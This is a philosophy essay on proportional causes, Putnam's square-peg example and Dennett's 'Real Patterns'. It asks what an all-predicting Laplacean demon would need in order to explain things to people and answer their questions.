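One way to find which facts made the difference is to imagine changing them. On the *interventionist* view of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward has developed in most detail, one thing causes another if some outside change to the first would change the second. Stephen Yablo's condition of *proportionality* adds that a well-chosen cause should include everything that makes a difference to the effect and no further detail. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson triangle but not at a blue one, so the proportional cause is that the triangle is red, not that it is scarlet.

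Dennett uses a similar test in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects crowd size far more than changing its colour or typeface does. Dennett concludes that the meaning has real causal power, which people can test in the ordinary way, by varying one thing at a time.

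The same test shows that Putnam's own explanation is too specific:

| Change to the peg | Square hole | Round hole |
|---|---|---|
| None (sides of 15/16 inch) | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Paint it red | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Make it of steel instead of wood | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Cut the sides to 7/8 inch | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Cut the sides to 5/8 inch | Fits | Fits |
| Use a peg with sides of 17/16 inch | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

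If the peg is cut from 15/16 to 7/8 inch, it still fits through the square hole and not the round one. For cubical pegs, this result depends on the sides being between about 0.71 inches, where the diagonal equals the width of the round hole, and 1 inch.

Every row describes a peg that could exist, which avoids a problem that Sober points out. Changing one factor while keeping the other fixed cannot settle whether the particles or the shape made the peg fit, because only the particles can be changed this way. The shape cannot change while every particle stays where it is. On the standard logical treatment, any statement about what would follow from an impossible change counts as true, so "the peg would still have fitted" and "the peg would not have fitted" would both be true.

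The demon can fill in a much longer table, with a row for every possible starting state $x$ and the resulting effect $f(x)$. The proportional cause groups two starting states together exactly when

$$f(x) = f(x').$$

This grouping follows from the table by logic alone. A logically omniscient observer who knows every row therefore also knows the grouping, including that it covers pegs of wood and steel but not pegs with sides of 5/8 inch. It is hard to see what else there is to know about why the peg fits. By the same reasoning, Martians who had worked out the effects of every movement the broker could have made would already know what Dennett said they were missing.

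But somebody has to choose the effect first. The ten-state world has 1,024 possible yes-or-no effects, and each groups the starting states in its own way. The demon knows all these groupings, just as it knows the value of every property, but it has no reason to single one out until somebody asks about a particular effect. The choice of possible changes also matters. If pegs could also be soft, a peg with sides of 17/16 inch might squeeze through the square hole, and size alone would no longer determine whether a peg goes through.

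The grouping can also be little more than a restatement of the effect. "The peg was in one of the states that lead to its fitting the square hole only" is perfectly proportional but useless to a carpenter. "The sides were between 0.71 and 1 inch" covers the same cubical pegs and helps the carpenter, who can measure a peg before trying it. The demon can calculate what any peg will do without measuring it, so the two descriptions are equally useful to it. It knows exactly which states belong together, and in that sense knows the abstraction, but it would use the carpenter's description only to communicate with a carpenter.

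### Answering people who know less

The demon would need summaries to talk to people, even if it didn't need them to think. At a billion numbers a second, it would take about two billion years to read out the full list of numbers for one cup of water, and someone who asks whether the water is cool enough to drink only wants a yes or no.

The demon might be able to satisfy a listener without understanding the question. It could treat the conversation as physics, calculate how the listener will react to every possible sound, and make whichever sound leads the listener to nod and say thank you. But a false answer can satisfy people as well as a true one, especially if they never find out it is false. If somebody asks whether any trees are still standing in a valley that nobody will ever visit, "yes" and "no" may get the same nod, so the listener's reaction doesn't show which is correct.

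The demon could instead calculate what the person *would* say if somebody took them to the valley. But the person might miss a real tree in fog or accept a plastic one in good light, so the demon needs to know which viewing conditions count, how long the person may look and whether they may cut into the bark. Each of these choices changes which microstates get the answer "yes", so together they define "tree" in terms of a person's judgement.

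Dennett also argues that the Martians could fail to recognise people as having beliefs, but couldn't lack the concept of belief if they communicate with one another. A Martian who wants to learn what another Martian knows, or to make a bet with one, has to treat the other as something with knowledge and aims. The same applies if a Martian wants to learn what a person knows, however well it can predict the person's movements. The argument covers only beings that have something to learn from each other or to agree on, and a demon that never speaks to anyone could do without the concept.

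Even the right vocabulary may not settle the answer. *Real Patterns* describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and use it to predict what she will do. The two sets mostly agree. Where they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a pattern in the failures that would improve their account. Dennett holds that no deeper fact need decide which set she really has. If somebody asks the demon whether Ella prefers steak to lobster, it can list what she will order every evening for the rest of her life, and what she would have ordered from any other menu. But if Brown's account gives one answer and Jones's the other, the person asking will have to decide what they meant by "prefers".
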